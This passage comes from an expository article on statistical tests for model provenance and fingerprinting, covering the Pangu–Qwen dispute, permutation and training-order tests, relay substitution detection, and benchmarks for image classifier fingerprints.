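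Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, set out the evidence. They looked at the four weight matrices, called Q, K, V and O, that each layer uses for attention. For each matrix they computed one number, the standard deviation of its weights, which gives a list of values from the first layer to the last:

$$S^Q = (\sigma^Q_1,\ \sigma^Q_2,\ \dots,\ \sigma^Q_L)$$

They did the same for K, V and O, then correlated Pangu's lists with Qwen's. The correlations were 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, averaging 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most other pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

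This is better evidence than Ko's because a correlation is not affected by the offset that inflated the LayerNorm cosines, and because Yoon and colleagues included other models for comparison. They also showed that the curves barely change in known derivatives, including Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba openly upcycled from a smaller Qwen model.

Centering removes a common average but leaves a common trend in place. If the spread of the weights tends to grow with depth in both models, the lists will correlate even if neither model was copied. For example, two imaginary four-layer models with spreads of (1, 2, 3, 5) and (2, 3, 5, 6) would have a correlation of 0.96. The background figures suggest that something like this happens in practice, because they run from 0.3 to 0.7, while lists without a common pattern should correlate at around zero on average.

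The scores within the Qwen family also cast doubt on the accusation. They ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues treat as natural variation among models with the same training infrastructure and methods. If similar methods can bring two models to 0.9 without one inheriting the other's weights, then 0.927 could mean that Huawei followed a recipe much like Alibaba's. Researchers could test this by training several models from scratch with Qwen's architecture and recipe and comparing them with each other. That would be very expensive at 14 billion parameters, but possible with smaller models.

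Part of the argument is circular. Huawei reported training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, and Yoon and colleagues say its remaining similarity to Qwen demonstrates that their fingerprint withstands training on that scale, which follows only if Pangu did come from Qwen. Their known derivatives are mostly fine-tuned models, which had far less further training. They also found very similar curves in the feed-forward layers, the other main part of each model, and called a coincidence extremely unlikely. They gave no calculation, and the only contrast they showed for those layers was one pair of Qwen models.

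The accusers also had evidence from Huawei's published code. It contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the news site TMTPost. The notice shows that Huawei used Qwen code, which its licence may well have allowed, but not that Huawei copied Qwen's weights. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). According to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, the lab said that it had trained Pangu from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend hardware, not by continuing the training of another company's model, and that it had properly licensed and marked all open-source components. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub.

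The dispute influenced later tools. *modelDNA* (2026) describes software for checking the ancestry of published models. It reports that people argued for days about the 0.927 score until they saw it alongside scores from unrelated pairs. The software therefore presents every score with a background distribution from its own database, and describes a match only as "statistically consistent with derivation". This would have prevented the Solar accusation. It would do less to settle the Pangu case unless the database contained independent models with recipes close to Qwen's.

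Pangu's score is unusual enough to justify an investigation, but it doesn't prove copying. Huawei could help its case most by releasing early checkpoints, much as Upstage offered a training record for Solar. Outsiders with both sets of weights could also compare the individual attention weights rather than their standard deviations, which reduce each matrix of millions of numbers to a single number. Even that comparison might be inconclusive if training on 13 trillion tokens had changed most of the weights.

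### Tiny p-values for innocent models

A formal statistical test can still produce false matches if it tests the wrong thing. Dataset inference, a well-known fingerprint for classifiers, assumes that a model handles its own training images differently from other images. The owner measures how much each image has to change before the source model switches to another label, then trains a second classifier to distinguish private training images from public ones by these distances. The owner repeats the measurements on the suspect model and concludes that it was stolen if the second classifier scores the private images significantly higher than the public ones.

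Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Holmes*, tested for false matches using two independently trained models. They fine-tuned a VGG16 network on one half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, and a ResNet18 network on the other half. The halves had no images in common, and neither model was trained from the other's weights or on its answers.

Dataset inference flagged the ResNet as stolen from the VGG with a p-value of $10^{-48}$, and the VGG as stolen from the ResNet with a p-value of $10^{-28}$. Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned a third model on noisy versions of the VGG's images. It labelled only 64% of photographs correctly, but the test still flagged it as stolen from the ResNet, with a p-value of $10^{-21}$.

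These p-values mean that luck would almost never produce such a large difference between the suspect's scores on the two sets of images. They don't mean that the chance of a false accusation was one in $10^{48}$, because something other than theft could also cause the difference. Zhu and colleagues think the models probably learned similar features from similar photographs. Collecting more images would only make the p-value smaller and the wrong verdict look more certain. A p-value limits false accusations when the null hypothesis covers every innocent explanation. An owner can arrange this more easily by planting a random secret in the model.

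The two models did share some training data, because both started from versions pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Their architectures differ, so neither could have inherited the other's weights. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier studies that found the same fault in models trained from scratch on similar data. Pretraining on ImageNet is also realistic, since few developers now train an image classifier from scratch.

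Their proposed remedy, Holmes, includes an independent look-alike built by the model's owner. The owner fine-tunes the same pretrained network again, without the half of the training images that the source model learned best. A classifier then learns to recognise features that the source model has and the look-alike lacks. This directly addresses the cause of the false matches. However, the innocent models in the main experiments were easier to tell apart from the source models. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned them on different image collections, whereas dataset inference had failed on models trained on two halves of the same collection.

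### When a flag is probably wrong

Language models can match the right family and the wrong one at about the same distance. *One Token Is Enough*, whose test compares single-token answers, places Cogito v2.1 closest to three DeepSeek models, at distances of 0.268 to 0.308. This is correct, because Cogito's developers started from a DeepSeek base. But Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, a documented derivative of Meta's Llama, came out closer to Qwen models, at 0.303, than to any Llama model. Nvidia's heavy further training had apparently overwritten the original resemblance.

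Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own in-house model, was at a distance of 0.141 from an open Qwen3 model, almost the same as the median distance between two samples from the same model (0.140). There may be an innocent explanation, but such a close match is a far better reason to ask Writer questions than a distance of 0.30 would be.

In the earlier example of screening 1,000 models, about half the flags were correct. With a weaker test and fewer true derivatives, most are wrong. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 suspects really derive from the source. The test wrongly flags 1% of independent models and catches 25% of derived ones, roughly what Shao and colleagues measured for TRAP at that false positive rate. The owner should expect about 10 false flags from the 995 innocent models and 1.25 correct flags from the 5 guilty ones. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of suspects that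 are derived, $t$ the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the probability that a flag is correct is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.005 \times 0.25}{0.005 \times 0.25 + 0.995 \times 0.01} \approx 0.11$$

So about one flag in nine is correct. Such a test can still help narrow down which models to examine more closely. For nine flags in ten to be correct, with everything else unchanged, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.014%, or one in 7,000 independently trained models.

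A second test can help only if its errors are independent of the first test's. A shared training recipe could raise all four of Pangu's attention scores at once, so together they may be little stronger as evidence than one score. The training record in the Solar dispute was a different kind of evidence, which a coincidence in the weights could not have affected.

### Zero false matches in n comparisons

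Developers of fingerprints often report that they found no false matches at all. The upper limits given earlier for such results come from a short calculation. If the true false positive rate is $f$, the probability of getting no false matches in $n$ independent comparisons is $(1-f)^n$. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of $f$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

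The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 100 comparisons and no false matches, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. To support the rate of 0.014% from the screening example, a developer would need about 21,000 comparisons with no false matches.

The comparisons must also be independent, so a large total can mislead. *One Token Is Enough* reports 27,060 comparisons between different models, but it gets that total from only 165 models by counting every pair in both directions. If one model gives unusually typical answers, it can come too close to dozens of others, and all those errors have a single cause. The twelve models compared by Yoon and colleagues form 66 pairs. Without Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the remaining ten form only five pairs in which no model appears twice. Even with no false matches, the upper limit on the false-match rate would then be 45%,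 as for the five negative pairs in the invented table. Counting all the overlapping pairs would give a much lower limit, but it would treat repeated use of the same models as new evidence. Several of the models also belong to the Qwen family, which makes them poor examples of independent training.

Developers could also report false-match rates separately for random pairs of models and for pairs with the same architecture, similar data and similar training recipes. If a method made no false matches in 300 random pairs and 10 closely matched ones, the 95% upper confidence limit on the false-match rate would be 1% for an ordinary suspect model but 26% for one built much like the source.

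## Tests whose error rate can be derived rather than measured

To measure a false positive rate, a developer has to find independent models, and these may not resemble the suspect. *STEMMA* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) describes a good recent method whose rate was measured this way. The method records a source model's unusual wrong answers to multiple-choice questions and checks whether the suspect repeats them. Over 770 pairs of models, it caught 87.8% of derived models at a 1% false positive rate. But the pairs came from only 56 public models, so at most 28 pairs could have no model in common. Even if 28 independent pairs produced no false match, the upper limit on the false positive rate would be about 10%.

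A few tests calculate the false positive rate instead of measuring it. They check for traces of random choices that the owner made while training the source model. An independent developer could not have known those choices, so they work like a secret that the owner didn't have to plant.

### A permutation test with five texts

Suppose an owner shuffles five texts and trains a model on them in the resulting order: A, B, C, D, E. Language models tend to memorize recent training text better, so a copy of the model should have memorized A least and E most. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that the suspect model has no connection with the owner's order.

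Five texts have 120 possible orders, and the shuffle made all of them equally likely. If the null hypothesis is true, the real order and the reshuffled ones are exchangeable, meaning no one could tell from the suspect model which one the owner used.

Suppose the suspect ranks the texts A, C, B, D, E, from least to most familiar. Five of the 120 possible orders match this ranking at least as well as the real order does: the identical order and the four that swap one pair of neighbours. The p-value, which is the probability of a match at least this good if the null hypothesis is true, is therefore 5/120, or 0.042. An owner who accuses only when the p-value is 0.05 or below will accuse at most 5% of independent models, whatever their architecture or training data.

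The owner can also choose a much stricter threshold. The earlier screening example needed a false positive rate of 0.014%. Supporting that rate by measurement would take about 21,000 clean comparisons, but with an exact test the owner can set the p-value threshold at 0.00014. Five texts are too few for this, because they have only 120 possible orders and the p-value can't go below 1/120. Ten texts are enough, with 3.6 million possible orders.

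### Renumbering the hidden units

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use the randomness of a model's initial weights. (Their lead author is not the Zhu of *Holmes*.) Each feed-forward layer contains thousands of hidden units, small calculations that the weights file lists in an arbitrary order. As with a model's channels, renumbering them consistently leaves the answers unchanged. The test uses this as follows:

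1. Before training, the owner draws the weights at random, so every numbering of the units is equally likely.
2. Standard training algorithms treat all units alike. If the owner had started from renumbered weights, training would have produced the same final model, renumbered in the same way.
3. The examiner can therefore renumber the finished source model at random and get copies that were just as likely to come out of training as the real one.
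4. The examiner compares the suspect with the source and with each copy. If the suspect is independent, the source has no reason to score higher than the copies.

In the Solar dispute, comparing Solar with shuffled copies of GLM's LayerNorm weights would have exposed the mistake, because the shuffled copies would also have scored about 0.99.

With 99 copies, the p-value can't go below 0.01. A faster version avoids making copies. It pairs each hidden unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether the pairs follow the original numbering, unit 1 with unit 1 and so on. This gives a p-value $p_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$, and Fisher's method combines the layers into one sum:

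$$-2\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\log p_\ell$$

If the models are independent, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with $2L$ degrees of freedom, so the examiner can convert it into an overall p-value.

Zhu and colleagues tested the weights of all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. For each of the 69 related pairs, the p-value was below $2.2 \times 10^{-308}$, about the smallest number that computers normally handle. The related models included Llemma, which was trained on 750 billion more tokens than Llama 2. Comparing outputs was much less reliable. CodeLlama is derived from Llama 2, but its outputs were less similar to Llama 2's than those of two independent models were. The weight test also linked the leaked miqu-1-70b to Llama 2, which agrees with the account from Mistral's chief executive.

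They also trained two 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same data, with different initial weights and data orders. The faster version gave p-values between 0.12 and 0.82, whether applied to the weights or the activations (the numbers the units compute). The Pangu dispute lacked this kind of closely matched comparison, although these two models were trained on only 18 billion tokens, while Huawei reported 13 trillion for Pangu.

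The guarantee on the false positive rate depends only on assumptions about how the owner trained the source model, so nothing the suspect's developer does can raise that rate. But a thief can hide a copy by renumbering its units, so Zhu and colleagues propose a robust version of the test. It pairs the two models' units twice, using a different set of activations each time, and checks whether the pairings agree. Any renumbering should reorder both sets in the same way. The robust test also works across architectures, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta probably kept when pruning it to make Llama 3.2-3B.

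The robust version has no proven false positive rate. Its scores on 141 independent pairs behaved like p-values, but this is a measured result rather than a proof. On the two models trained from scratch, its score fell from 0.81 after 100 million tokens to 0.027 after 18 billion. At least one of four independent scores would be that low about one time in ten, so this is only weak evidence of a problem. Training such a pair for longer would show whether the score keeps falling.

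### Reading the order of the training data

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the five-text example into a practical test. The title refers to a palimpsest, a parchment on which traces of erased writing remain beneath newer writing. Similarly, later training text weakens the traces of earlier text in a language model without removing them.

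The examiner samples excerpts $x_i$ from the source's training data, notes the position $t_i$ of each, and obtains the probability $\mu(x_i)$ that the suspect gives to each excerpt. Some text is easy for any model to predict, so the examiner divides by the probability $\mu_0(x_i)$ from an independent reference model. The test statistic is the rank correlation between this ratio and the training position:

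$$\rho\left(\left\{\log\frac{\mu(x_i)}{\mu_0(x_i)}\right\},\ \{t_i\}\right)$$

If the owner shuffled the training data, as developers usually do, the distribution of this correlation is known for a suspect model developed independently, so the p-value can be calculated from it.

The correlations are small, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. Kuditipudi and colleagues used 100,000 excerpts of 64 tokens for derivatives of Pythia and between one and five million for derivatives of OLMo. (The developers of both model families published their training data in order.) The p-value was at most $10^{-8}$ for 25 of 29 fine-tuned Pythia models and below $10^{-4}$ for all 12 OLMo models. The four weakest results came from the smallest models, and in three of these, fine-tuning had badly damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text. One of them had a p-value of 0.64,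 so the test failed to detect that it was derived from Pythia.

The test also revealed what looks like a labelling error in pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use to study training. According to its documentation, the model was trained on a version of the data without duplicates, but the test gave a p-value of 0.91 for the order of that version and $10^{-60}$ for the order of the version with duplicates.

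If the host returns only text, the examiner can prompt the suspect model to continue each excerpt and count how often it produces the right token. With three million excerpts and one attempt at each, this test gave a p-value of 0.00016 for an OLMo model. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that testing a commercial service would cost about $180 at May 2025 prices for a small OpenAI model.

A good reference model is harder to get, because few companies will have a sibling model trained on almost the same data in a different order. For one Pythia model, 20 million tokens of queries gave a p-value of $8 \times 10^{-20}$ with such a sibling as the reference, 0.008 with Llama 3, and 0.21 with no reference. A poor reference can make the test miss a copy but can't cause a false match, as long as the reference is independent of the order of the owner's training data.

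Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried to identify a model from text alone, such as a series of social media posts. They compared the text's probability under the source model with its probability under versions whose last stage of training used reshuffled data. For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but the results varied widely. The p-values from this test are approximate. Another test, which counts phrases the text shares with the training data, gives exact p-values but needed about a million tokens, even for an unaltered copy.

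Outsiders can check the result only if they have the training data in the order it was used. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. Outsiders would also need proof that the record is genuine, because an owner could query the suspect model first and then invent an order that produces any p-value the owner wants.

### Comparing a suspect with control models

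Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, need neither weights nor a training record. They send the same random short prompts to the suspect, the source and several control models that are unrelated to the suspect, and record the first token of each answer. The source's similarity to the suspect, $\mu$, is the share of prompts on which the two give the same token, and $\mu_i$ is the same figure for control model $i$. For each control, they test the null hypothesis

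$$\mu \le \mu_i$$

The suspect counts as derived from the source only if the test rejects the null hypothesis for every control. A correction for multiple tests keeps the total risk of a wrong rejection at 5%.

The test caught 80–90% of derived models, and 90–95% of its flags were correct, using 3,000 prompts per model on two collections totalling more than 600 models. Choosing prompts on which the known models disagree reduced the number of prompts to 500 but removed the formal guarantee.

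The 5% guarantee covers only luck in the choice of prompts. It doesn't cover badly chosen controls, or independent models that agree because they learned from similar data, and Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calculate those risks. In the larger collection, the share of correct flags fell from 95% with 500 prompts to 92% with 2,000, because the extra prompts let the test detect weaker similarities, some of which were unrelated to derivation. With four randomly chosen controls instead of 57, fewer than 10% of the flags were correct.

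Kuditipudi and colleagues found a false match between two Pythia models trained independently, one on a dataset and the other on the same dataset with duplicates removed. The two models gave the same token 80% of the time, while one fine-tuned copy agreed with its source only 77% of the time and no control model exceeded 65%. They calculated a p-value of about $10^{-5}$ for the independent pair. They used excerpts from the training data as prompts, not random text, which may have increased the agreement. Still, with 1,000 prompts, a lead of 15 percentage points over the closest control would easily pass the test that Nikolić and colleagues propose.

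*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later method that returns a set of models related to the suspect. It repeatedly looks for a model that is significantly more similar to the suspect than expected, adds it to the set, and stops when no remaining model qualifies. The set contains all the true relatives with at least a preset probability. This guarantee limits how often the method misses a relative, but it doesn't cover false accusations.

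### References from the wrong conversation

A valid statistical test can flag honest hosts if the examiner collects the reference answers under different conditions from the host's answers. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) studies relays, hosts that resell access to other companies' models. A dishonest relay might send the first four turns of a conversation to Claude Sonnet, which the customer is paying for, and the rest to a cheaper model. Later turns cost more because each request includes the whole conversation so far. In an eight-turn conversation, switching after the fourth turn saves the relay 52–61% of the bill.

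The null hypothesis here is that the relay is running the advertised model. Rejecting it means the models differ, whereas rejecting the null hypothesis in a theft test means they are related.

Tian found that the substitute takes on the fingerprint of the model it replaces. A classifier trained to recognise models by their writing detected DeepSeek in 97% of its replies when DeepSeek had written the whole conversation, but in only 72% when it had taken over from Sonnet. For Haiku, Anthropic's cheaper model, the rate fell from 87% to 54%. When DeepSeek replaced OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, detection fell only from 98% to 92%. Retraining the classifier on conversations with a switch raised the rate for DeepSeek replacing Sonnet to 83%, but the rate for MiniMax, a substitute the classifier had never seen, stayed at 55%.

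Style causes most of the effect. Much of the effect disappeared when Tian had another model paraphrase the earlier turns, and when a third model rewrote them in its own style, the substitute's replies became more like that model's. Direct copying explains little, since only 1.3% of DeepSeek's eight-token sequences appeared earlier in the conversation.

Asking for a coin flip or a random number avoids this problem, and these probes detected every substitute. But a long conversation also changes an honest model's answers. When asked for a random digit, Google's Gemma-3-27B chose 3 94% of the time in a fresh conversation, but 7 77% of the time in a long one. With thresholds set on fresh conversations, random-number probes flagged the honest Gemma in every long session and the honest Sonnet in 28% of them. Five of the nine models were wrongly flagged in more than 15% of long sessions.

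Model Equality Testing rejected each of the nine honest models in 55–100% of trials. It compared their answers with references from fresh conversations, and the preceding conversation had changed the distribution of answers. The single-token test in *One Token Is Enough* also uses references from fresh conversations, so it may have the same weakness. A test using factual questions at the edge of a model's knowledge did better. It flagged 3% of honest sessions and 97% of substitutes when Tian allowed for the model's normal variation.

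Tian's solution, called Lineup, takes the references from the same conversation:

1. At a chosen turn, the examiner sends the conversation so far to the official model $m$ times and collects its replies.
2. A classifier scores how typical each reply is of the claimed model, including the relay's reply.
3. The examiner counts the references that score below the relay's reply. If there are $r$ of them and no ties, the p-value for the turn is

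$$u = \frac{r + V}{m + 1}$$

where $V$ is a random number between 0 and 1.

4. Fisher's method combines the p-values from several turns.

If the relay is honest and uses the same settings as the examiner, its reply is exchangeable with the references, so the reply is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With four references, an honest reply ranks last one time in five, so a single last place is weak evidence against the relay. If the relay's reply ranks last at four turns in a row, with $u$ around 0.1 each time, the combined p-value is 0.018.

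Tian tested Lineup on Sonnet and GPT-6.1 Sol with four references at each of four turns. It flagged 5.6% of 160 honest sessions, close to the intended 5%, and caught 81% of 240 sessions with a substitute model. The detection rate ranged from 57% when MiniMax replaced Sol to 97% for two other pairs. The 16 extra requests cost about $0.45 for Sonnet. A variant that compares the replies in more detail caught every substitute, with a false positive rate of about 5%.

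Lineup often misses relays that switch models only occasionally. In tests on open models, it detected about 35% of relays that used a different model for a quarter of the later turns, even after eight turns. A relay operator who knows the classifier can also generate eight replies and send the most Sonnet-like one. This cut detection from 90% to 78% in similar tests.

The delay between collecting the replies and the references may also matter. When Tian collected the references two to four days after the replies, Lineup flagged 3 of 24 honest sessions. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, at least three flags would occur by chance about one time in nine, so this is weak evidence that the provider's model had changed. Collecting the references at the same time as the replies is still a sensible precaution.

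### What a tiny p-value rules out

A p-value of $10^{-100}$ rules out one precise null hypothesis. It does not prove theft, because other innocent explanations remain, and which ones remain depends on the test.

| Test | What a tiny p-value rules out | Innocent explanations that remain | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renumbered hidden units | Independent initial weights | A shared public base model or random seed | Distilled models; copies with renumbered units |
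| Training order | No connection with the owner's data order | A shared base; training on published data in its published order | Small copies damaged by fine-tuning |
| Control models | A lead over the controls due to luck in the prompts | Similar training data; unsuitable controls | Heavily altered copies |
| Lineup | The claimed model, run with the same settings | Different settings; an update between reply and reference | Occasional substitution |

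A shared base is probably the most common of these explanations, because many developers fine-tune the same public models. Vicuna 1.5 and Orca 2 both derive from Llama 2 and neither was made from the other, but the hidden-unit test gives the pair a p-value below $10^{-307}$. Zhu and colleagues say that their tests can't distinguish a common ancestor from direct copying.

Distillation could also produce a low p-value in the data-order test, even if no weights were copied. A teacher's text depends on how the teacher learned, so a student trained on that text is not strictly independent of the teacher's data order. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested models that had inherited weights, so it is unknown how strongly a student would show this dependence.

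The data-order test may still get around the problem of a shared base. It works for any stage of training in which the developer shuffled the data, so a company that fine-tuned a public model could test for the order of its own fine-tuning data, which other derivatives of the same base would never have seen. But a fine-tuning dataset may be too small. Kuditipudi and colleagues got a p-value of about $10^{-66}$ for a Pythia model using 40,000 excerpts, but they tested only the order of pretraining data. It is unknown how many fine-tuning examples the test would need.

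## Why a simple baseline matched the best methods on image benchmarks

Most fingerprinting methods have no calculated error rate, so their developers test them on a benchmark, a collection of positive and negative pairs. Developers usually report that a new method beats the older ones. In December 2024, Godinot and colleagues reported that a rule that can be stated in one sentence did about as well as the best published methods for image classifiers. Either years of work on fingerprints had achieved very little, or benchmark scores did not separate good methods from mediocre ones.

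### ModelReuse and SACBench

Godinot and colleagues used two existing benchmarks. Li, Zhang and colleagues introduced the first, ModelReuse, in *ModelDiff* (2021). They retrained two public networks, ResNet18 and MobileNetV2, to recognise either 102 kinds of flower or 120 breeds of dog, then pruned, quantized and distilled the results. They also extracted 12 models by training a network with a different architecture on another model's outputs. For comparison, they made 28 models that inherited nothing from the two public networks. The benchmark has 114 models and 144 positive pairs.

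The second benchmark, SACBench, comes from *Are You Stealing My Model?* (Guan, Liang and He, 2022). It uses CIFAR-10, the same collection of small photographs as the *Holmes* experiment, and gives half of the training images to the source's owner and half to an imaginary thief. The thief either alters a copy of the source or trains a new model on the source's answers, which give either the probability of each label or only the top label. In one version the thief also uses adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist images subtly altered to fool it. The benchmark has 20 independent models, five for each of four architectures.

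Godinot and colleagues reimplemented four published methods:

- IPGuard sends images near the classification boundary.
- ModelDiff pairs each ordinary image with an altered version and records how far apart the model's two answers are.
- SAC records how similar a model's answers to different images are to one another.
- ZestOfLIME sends many variants of each image.

They also tried plain random images. They built about 100 new methods by recombining the query, representation and detection steps of the four methods, and many were worse than the originals. The most useful change was to the choice of images. IPGuard caught 10 percentage points more of the derived models on ModelReuse when it built its probes from images that the source model misclassifies.

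### The Anna Karenina Heuristic

The baseline uses unaltered images that the owner's model mislabels, as the company in the earlier bird example did. The owner sends one to the suspect model and flags the suspect if it gives the same wrong label. Godinot and colleagues call this the Anna Karenina Heuristic, after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike while unhappy ones differ. Similarly, good classifiers differ mainly in their mistakes.

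An exact copy of the source model makes all the same mistakes, so the test always detects it. For any other model, a short calculation gives a lower limit on how often its output will differ from the source's on inputs the source gets wrong.

Suppose the source and the suspect each label 900 out of 1,000 images correctly, and give different labels on 150. When they differ on an image that the source gets right, the suspect must be wrong, and it is wrong on only 100 images. So at most 100 of the differences fall on images that the source gets right, and at least 50 fall on the 100 images that it gets wrong. If the owner picks one of the images that the source gets wrong at random, the suspect will disagree with the source at least half the time.

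In general, let $d$ be the share of images on which the two models differ, $a$ the source's accuracy and $a'$ the suspect's. Then

$$P(\text{labels differ} \mid \text{source is wrong}) \;\ge\; \frac{d-(1-a')}{1-a} = \frac{0.15-0.10}{0.10} = 0.5$$

If the owner draws ten of the source's mistakes at random, the probability that the suspect repeats all ten is at most $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001. If the owner instead draws ten images from the whole collection, the probability that the two models agree on all ten is $0.85^{10}$, or about 0.2. Using mistakes therefore makes a match on all ten at least 200 times less likely for this suspect.

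The limit is weaker for independent models that closely resemble the source. If the two models differ on only 12% of images, the suspect might disagree on as few as 20% of the source's mistakes, and ten agreements in a row could happen 11% of the time. If they differ on 10% or fewer, the limit is zero or negative and provides no guarantee. The hidden-unit test in the previous section doesn't have this problem. To calculate the limit, the owner also needs to know $d$ and $a'$, which requires first sending the suspect many ordinary images.

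Repeating the test lowers the rate of false accusations. Godinot and colleagues write that it lowers the false negative rate, but an exact copy never fails the test, so there are no false negatives to reduce. Their conference poster has a related error, giving the lower limit for the verdict "stolen" when the proof derives it for "benign". They also suggest a majority vote over the repeated tests, which would not help in the example above, because a suspect that repeats half of the source's mistakes would still agree on six or more out of ten tests 38% of the time. The owner would have to require agreement on all ten tests, or nearly all.

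However, requiring complete agreement works only for exact copies. The calculation counts every model that differs from the source as innocent, including a fine-tuned copy that no longer makes one in ten of the source's mistakes. To catch altered copies, the owner has to accept a lower share of agreements, and only experiments can show where to set the threshold.

### Results by type of theft

Godinot and colleagues gave each method 100 queries and allowed 5% false positives. Every method caught all exact and fine-tuned copies. The table shows the share each method caught for the other kinds of derived model. "Transferred" means the thief retrained a copy for a related task.

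| Method | Quantized | Transferred | Pruned | Extracted from probabilities | Extracted from labels | Extracted from labels, with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| IPGuard | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| ModelDiff | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| ZestOfLIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
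| SAC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.92 |

Copied weights are easy to detect in these tests, even after the thief has altered them. Extracted models are much harder to detect, especially when the thief saw only labels. IPGuard caught 12% of those, not far above the 5% of independent models it was allowed to flag. An extracted model learns the source's answers to ordinary images, but this training does little to put its classification boundary in exactly the same place.

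In the last column, SAC and the baseline caught more thieves who used adversarial training than thieves who didn't. This is probably because SACBench is easier for these two methods, and only SACBench includes adversarial training, while both benchmarks include ordinary extraction from labels. The difference isn't evidence that adversarial training makes a thief easier to catch. The column shows that IPGuard, which depends on altered images, fails against models trained to resist them.

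More queries would not have helped much. Most methods stopped improving after about 50 queries on ModelReuse and 100 on SACBench. SAC and ModelDiff got worse between 100 and 400 queries.

### Two faults in the benchmarks

The first problem is that easy tasks dominate the overall scores. The original ModelReuse results are an extreme example. Li and colleagues counted ModelDiff as correct on a positive pair if it scored that pair above all 71 of the negative pairs they compared it with. ModelDiff was correct on 132 of the 144 positive pairs (91.7%) and missed only the 12 models extracted into a different architecture. A method that also detected those 12 would score just 8.3 percentage points higher.

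The second problem is that derived and independent models are easy to tell apart in SACBench. Godinot and colleagues measured how often each suspect disagreed with its source on inputs the source misclassified. In SACBench the derived models disagreed much less often than the independent ones, and the two groups were well separated, while in ModelReuse they overlapped considerably. The disagreement rates also varied less in SACBench, which suggests that its models are not diverse enough. Guan and colleagues had reported an AUC of 1.00 for a version of SAC against all six kinds of fine-tuning, pruning and extraction they tried on CIFAR-10, so later methods could not improve on that score.

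However, SACBench is not easy for every method. Apart from SAC and the baseline, the methods scored about the same on both benchmarks. The baseline measures the same distance that separates SACBench's pairs so well, so it was bound to do well there. A benchmark whose pairs were far apart near the classification boundary might have favoured IPGuard instead.

SACBench is also small. It has 20 independent models, five for each of four architectures, so one false match gives a false positive rate of 5%. If the method uses a fixed threshold, its true false positive rate could then be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence.

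### Whether the published methods add anything

The more complex methods may still be useful, even though the baseline matched them. Every method caught every fine-tuned copy, so the tie doesn't show which would do best on a harder task. The methods do differ on extraction, where SAC beat the baseline all three times. Godinot and colleagues describe their baseline as equal to or better than all the earlier methods, but it clearly lost on extraction from labels, 0.46 to 0.59.

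Part of SAC's lead may come from having more information. Godinot and colleagues list it as a method that reads the suspect model's probabilities, while the baseline needs only labels. ZestOfLIME was at a disadvantage because it got only 100 queries here, while its published version used between 1,000 and 128,000. The 100-query limit is a fair test for an owner who wants to avoid attention, but it doesn't show how well the method works with more queries.

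The baseline is roughly a simplified version of SAC, its strongest competitor. Two years earlier, Guan and colleagues had built a version of SAC on images that the source and several imitations of it all misclassify. The baseline also uses mistakes but drops the correlations. On models extracted from labels, the detection rate was 7% with random images, 46% with the source's mistakes, and 59% with SAC's more elaborate method, so most of the improvement came from choosing better images.

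However, a source model can make too few mistakes to use. Collecting 100 mistakes takes about 1,000 labelled images if the source is 90% accurate, and about 10,000 if it is 99% accurate. The images should also be new to the source, since it will have learned the right answers to most of its training images. When Guan and colleagues used only 100 photographs, the few that the source misclassified worked no better than ordinary ones, with an average AUC of 0.94 for both. Methods that alter images can produce as many probes as necessary.

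The baseline also needs the suspect to use the same labels as the source. If a thief retrains a flower classifier to recognise medical scans, there are no shared mistakes to look for. Li and colleagues designed ModelDiff for such cases. It compares the distances between a model's own answers, so the two models can have different labels. The baseline still scored 1.00 on transferred models, as did IPGuard, which also compares labels, so the thief in that task had probably kept the original categories.

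### Newer methods against the baseline

At least two methods published in 2026 beat the baseline in their own papers' comparisons. The same four researchers developed both. The first, *IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), alters images until they lie near the point where the boundaries between all the classes meet, and groups them in fives. The owner then makes nine altered copies of the source model and nine independent models, and keeps the groups of images that best tell the two sets apart.

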